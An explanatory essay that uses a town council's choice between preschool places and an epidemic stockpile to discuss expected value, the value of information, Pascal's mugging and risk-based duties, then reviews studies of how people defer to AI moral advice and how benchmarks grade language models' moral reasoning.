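*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) discusses two challenges to this approach. One is that it may implicitly rely on the probabilities it is meant to do without. If the council tolerates a shortfall of only 70 units, the split fails when the chance is above about 5.7% and the stockpile fails when it is below 1.3%. The council would naturally want to know which of those is more likely, but if it could tell, it wouldn't have needed the rule. The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a good enough option rather than look for the best one while giving weight to robustness.

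### Paying to learn

The council could delay the decision and try to learn more. Suppose the adviser thinks the true chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, so buying the stockpile now is worth 300 units. If a study could reveal the true figure, the council would fund the places at 1% (200 units) and buy the stockpile at 5% (500 units), for an average of 350, so the study would be worth up to 50 units.

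Real studies are less reliable. If a study gave the right answer 80% of the time, a low result would bring the average chance down to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, and the council would fund the places, which are worth 200 units. A high result would raise the chance to 4.2%, and the stockpile would be worth 420. The average is 310, so this study is worth only 10 units. A study that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a low result would leave the chance at 2.2%, above the threshold, and the council would buy the stockpile either way.

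Testing the masks might be a better use of the money. Suppose the council thinks the supplies are equally likely to save 5,000 or 10,000 units in an epidemic, and that the chance of an epidemic is 3%. Buying now has an expected value of 225 units. If tests could show which figure is right, the council would buy the supplies only if they worked well, and the expected value would rise to 250. The tests are worth the difference of 25 units, which is more than the study that is right 80% of the time, and engineers could finish them long before 2046.

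Waiting a year to see whether an epidemic arrives would teach the council almost nothing, since one quiet year barely distinguishes a low risk from a higher one. During that year, the town would have no stockpile and a year's intake of children would miss their places. That is the main objection to waiting. Asking for "more research" can also be an excuse for not deciding.

People who use ranges face a more theoretical objection. The mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that new information is, roughly speaking, always worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White to explain how ranges partly undermine this result. A friend knows whether a claim is true, but you know nothing about it. She writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She hides which side is heads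 and tosses the coin. Before you look, your probability for heads is exactly 50%. If the claim lands face up, the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability for heads is now as vague as your probability for the claim. The same happens if the denial lands face up. A council that uses ranges could therefore pay for a study and end up less sure what to do.

### Ignoring what nobody can score

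If an adviser uses only premises that somebody can score, leaving out the chance of an epidemic has the same effect as setting it to zero. The stockpile would then be worth nothing, even if it could save ten million units. Preschool would lose most of its value too. If each of the 400 children gains 0.05 units in the first year, the total is 20 units, a tenth of the estimated lifetime gain. Such a policy favours quick results over prevention and long-term investment, without any argument that quick results matter more.

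Accepting every unscorable premise has the opposite problem. Suppose a salesman tells the council that his device will prevent a cosmic catastrophe and save a trillion units. The council gives him a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, so the device is worth 1,000 expected units, over three times as much as the stockpile. If the council lowers the chance to one in a trillion, he can bring the expected value back to 1,000 by raising his claim to a quadrillion units. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger without a weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. *How to think about an uncertain future*, another forum post, similarly complains that some longtermists rely on rough expected-value calculations and worry little about how uncertain these are as long as the numbers are huge.

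The council could make its probability fall at least as fast as the salesman's claim grows, so that he gains nothing by exaggerating. This is partly reasonable, because anyone can say "quadrillion" as easily as "trillion". But a council that applied the rule strictly would also struggle to believe good evidence that a vast number of lives were at stake. The council could instead ignore all chances below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This fails when small risks add up. If 50,000 independent hazards each had a one-in-two-million chance of destroying the town, the total risk would be about 2.5%, and the council would ignore all of it.

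The case for the stockpile doesn't depend on solving this problem. The estimated chance of an epidemic is a few per cent, epidemics have happened many times, and scientists understand how they spread. The salesman has offered neither a precedent nor a mechanism. An adviser can accept premises that nobody can score and still insist on evidence for them. This standard is harder to apply to disasters that have a plausible mechanism but no precedent, because estimates of their probability may rest mostly on judgement.

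### Promises and other duties

Suppose the council promised the preschool places to parents last year. Someone who thinks promises bind whatever the consequences can advise the council to keep its word without any view about epidemics. The relevant facts are mostly recent and easy to check, such as what the council said and whether parents turned down other places because of the promise.

Critics reply that duties need judgements of risk too. Few people think the promise would still bind a council that knew an epidemic was certain. If it stops binding at some probability, the adviser has to estimate the chance of an epidemic. If breaking the promise counts as a loss of 300 units, the break-even probability is (200 + 300) ÷ 10,000 = 5%, which is still within the plausible range. A duty not to endanger others also depends on risk. Every car journey has a small chance of killing a pedestrian,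 so the duty must either forbid driving or apply only above some level of risk. But a fixed limit on each act allows many acts whose combined risk exceeds it. If the limit is one in 10,000, a person could do 100 things that each carry a risk of one in 20,000, with a combined risk about 50 times the limit.

Defenders of duties can answer that a rough estimate is often enough. If only an emergency releases the council from its promise, and an emergency means a chance above 50%, every estimate from 0.5% to 6% leads to the same advice, which is to keep the promise. The adviser still has to judge that the risk is below 50%, but hardly anybody disputes that.

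### How people respond to moral advice from AI

Listing the premises behind advice helps only if the recipient reads them critically. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of whether people do.

In the first study, 189 people in the UK considered six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. The language model GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice on each. Some participants saw only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice. Landes and colleagues told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. On a 100-point scale, people who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish option. The supposed source made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher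 as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people could judge the adviser's quality for themselves by first putting questions to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38. Everyone then read sensible-sounding advice, supposedly from the same chatbot, on a dilemma they had already answered. Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and Landes and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot's bad record made it less persuasive. A few silly answers are much weaker evidence against an adviser than a long record of failed forecasts, but the result suggests that people may not use a track record even when they have one.

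They might have ignored the record because they were judging the reasons for themselves. To test this, the third study gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, with no reasons, or with absurd ones (for example, that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated). The advice without reasons restated the dilemma at similar length, and it moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option. The averages imply that advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points away from the selfish option, which the researchers had not predicted.

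Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. But the good reasons may have been too obvious to add anything, since most people already know that $300 is more than $200. The dilemmas were also hypothetical and the stakes low, so a council might be more careful. If the conclusion is right, though, unscorable premises are a particular danger. "40% of these children would otherwise go without preschool" sounds sensible whether or not it is true, so it would not make people suspicious as the sentient laptops did. None of the three studies tested a plausible but false premise.

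Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked which kind of adviser people want. The "wrong reasons" are based on values that the person ranks lower, not on false facts. A questionnaire measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, who then compared three AI advisers on eight dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option the person's values favoured, citing those values. The second recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who cares about her friend Maya to skip Maya's birthday party, because a lasting friendship means not overextending herself.

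People chose to ask the third adviser most often (40% of the time), followed by the adviser that matched both their values and their favoured option (31%) and the one that matched only the option (29%). This preference did not persist when they picked advisers for new tasks, and many then wanted no adviser at all. They declined an adviser 12% of the time when they would only consult it, 27% when it would draft a message for them, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

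This is mildly encouraging for an adviser who shares the council's values but disputes its facts, since people seem willing to hear a contrary recommendation that is based on what they care about. But Park and colleagues measured only whom people chose to ask, not whether the advice made them reconsider. They also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, and some people may have preferred the other.

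### What tests of AI moral reasoning grade

If people often accept premises that merely sound sensible, it matters whether anyone checks the premises that AI advisers use. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 (75%) compare the model's verdicts with a reference answer, 27 (39%) rate the quality of its reasoning, and only three (4%) test whether it can tell when it needs more information. Some papers that analyse errors record when a model misunderstands the facts of a scenario, but whoever wrote the scenario supplied those facts, so this shows only whether the model read the case correctly.

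Nearly all the tests also pick out the morally relevant facts in advance. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. A real council would give its adviser enrolment records, epidemic forecasts and a lot of irrelevant paperwork.

*MOREBENCH* (2025) goes further than most tests in grading how a model reasons. It has 1,000 moral scenarios, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3. A response might gain points for identifying a conflict between values or lose them for giving harmful advice. Models met roughly four-fifths of the criteria on avoiding harm but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations logically.

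Two of its instructions come close to the procedure for the town. A response should avoid unwarranted assumptions and state any it has to make in order to continue. It may also work out what would follow from different assumptions. But the instructions have no separate category for factual accuracy. In one scenario, a Himalayan expedition must choose between protecting a sick climber and collecting medical data. One criterion gives the maximum weight to explaining that turning back could jeopardise a treatment that might save several lives. A response can meet this criterion without saying how likely the treatment is, or whether another expedition could collect the same data.

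Other scenarios supply the probabilities. In one, a judge must choose between a 5-year sentence, which the defendant would probably serve in full, and a 25-year sentence with a 70% chance of being overturned, possibly leaving no prison time. A judge who cared only about expected years served would compare 5 years with 7.5, and would find the two sentences equal if the chance of reversal were 80%. The decision could depend on whether 70% is right, but the scenario gives the model that figure as a fact.

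*Beyond Ethical Alignment* has models list the consequences of each action and explicitly assumes that they can identify those consequences. It grades only how the models derive moral precepts from values and apply those precepts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model to give more stable verdicts, but the verdicts were no more valid. They warn that such a model would argue confidently from whatever premises a user gave it. They did not release the models they trained.

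None of these evaluations checks whether a model's own estimates of counterfactuals, distant effects or rare disasters are accurate. Most such estimates can't be checked, but researchers could still test how a model uses them. They could give it the town's case, including the council's moral premises and a 1.5% chance of an epidemic, and check that its recommendation switches from the places to the stockpile when they change the 40% to 20%. They could also give the 40% without a source and see whether the model asks where the figure came from.
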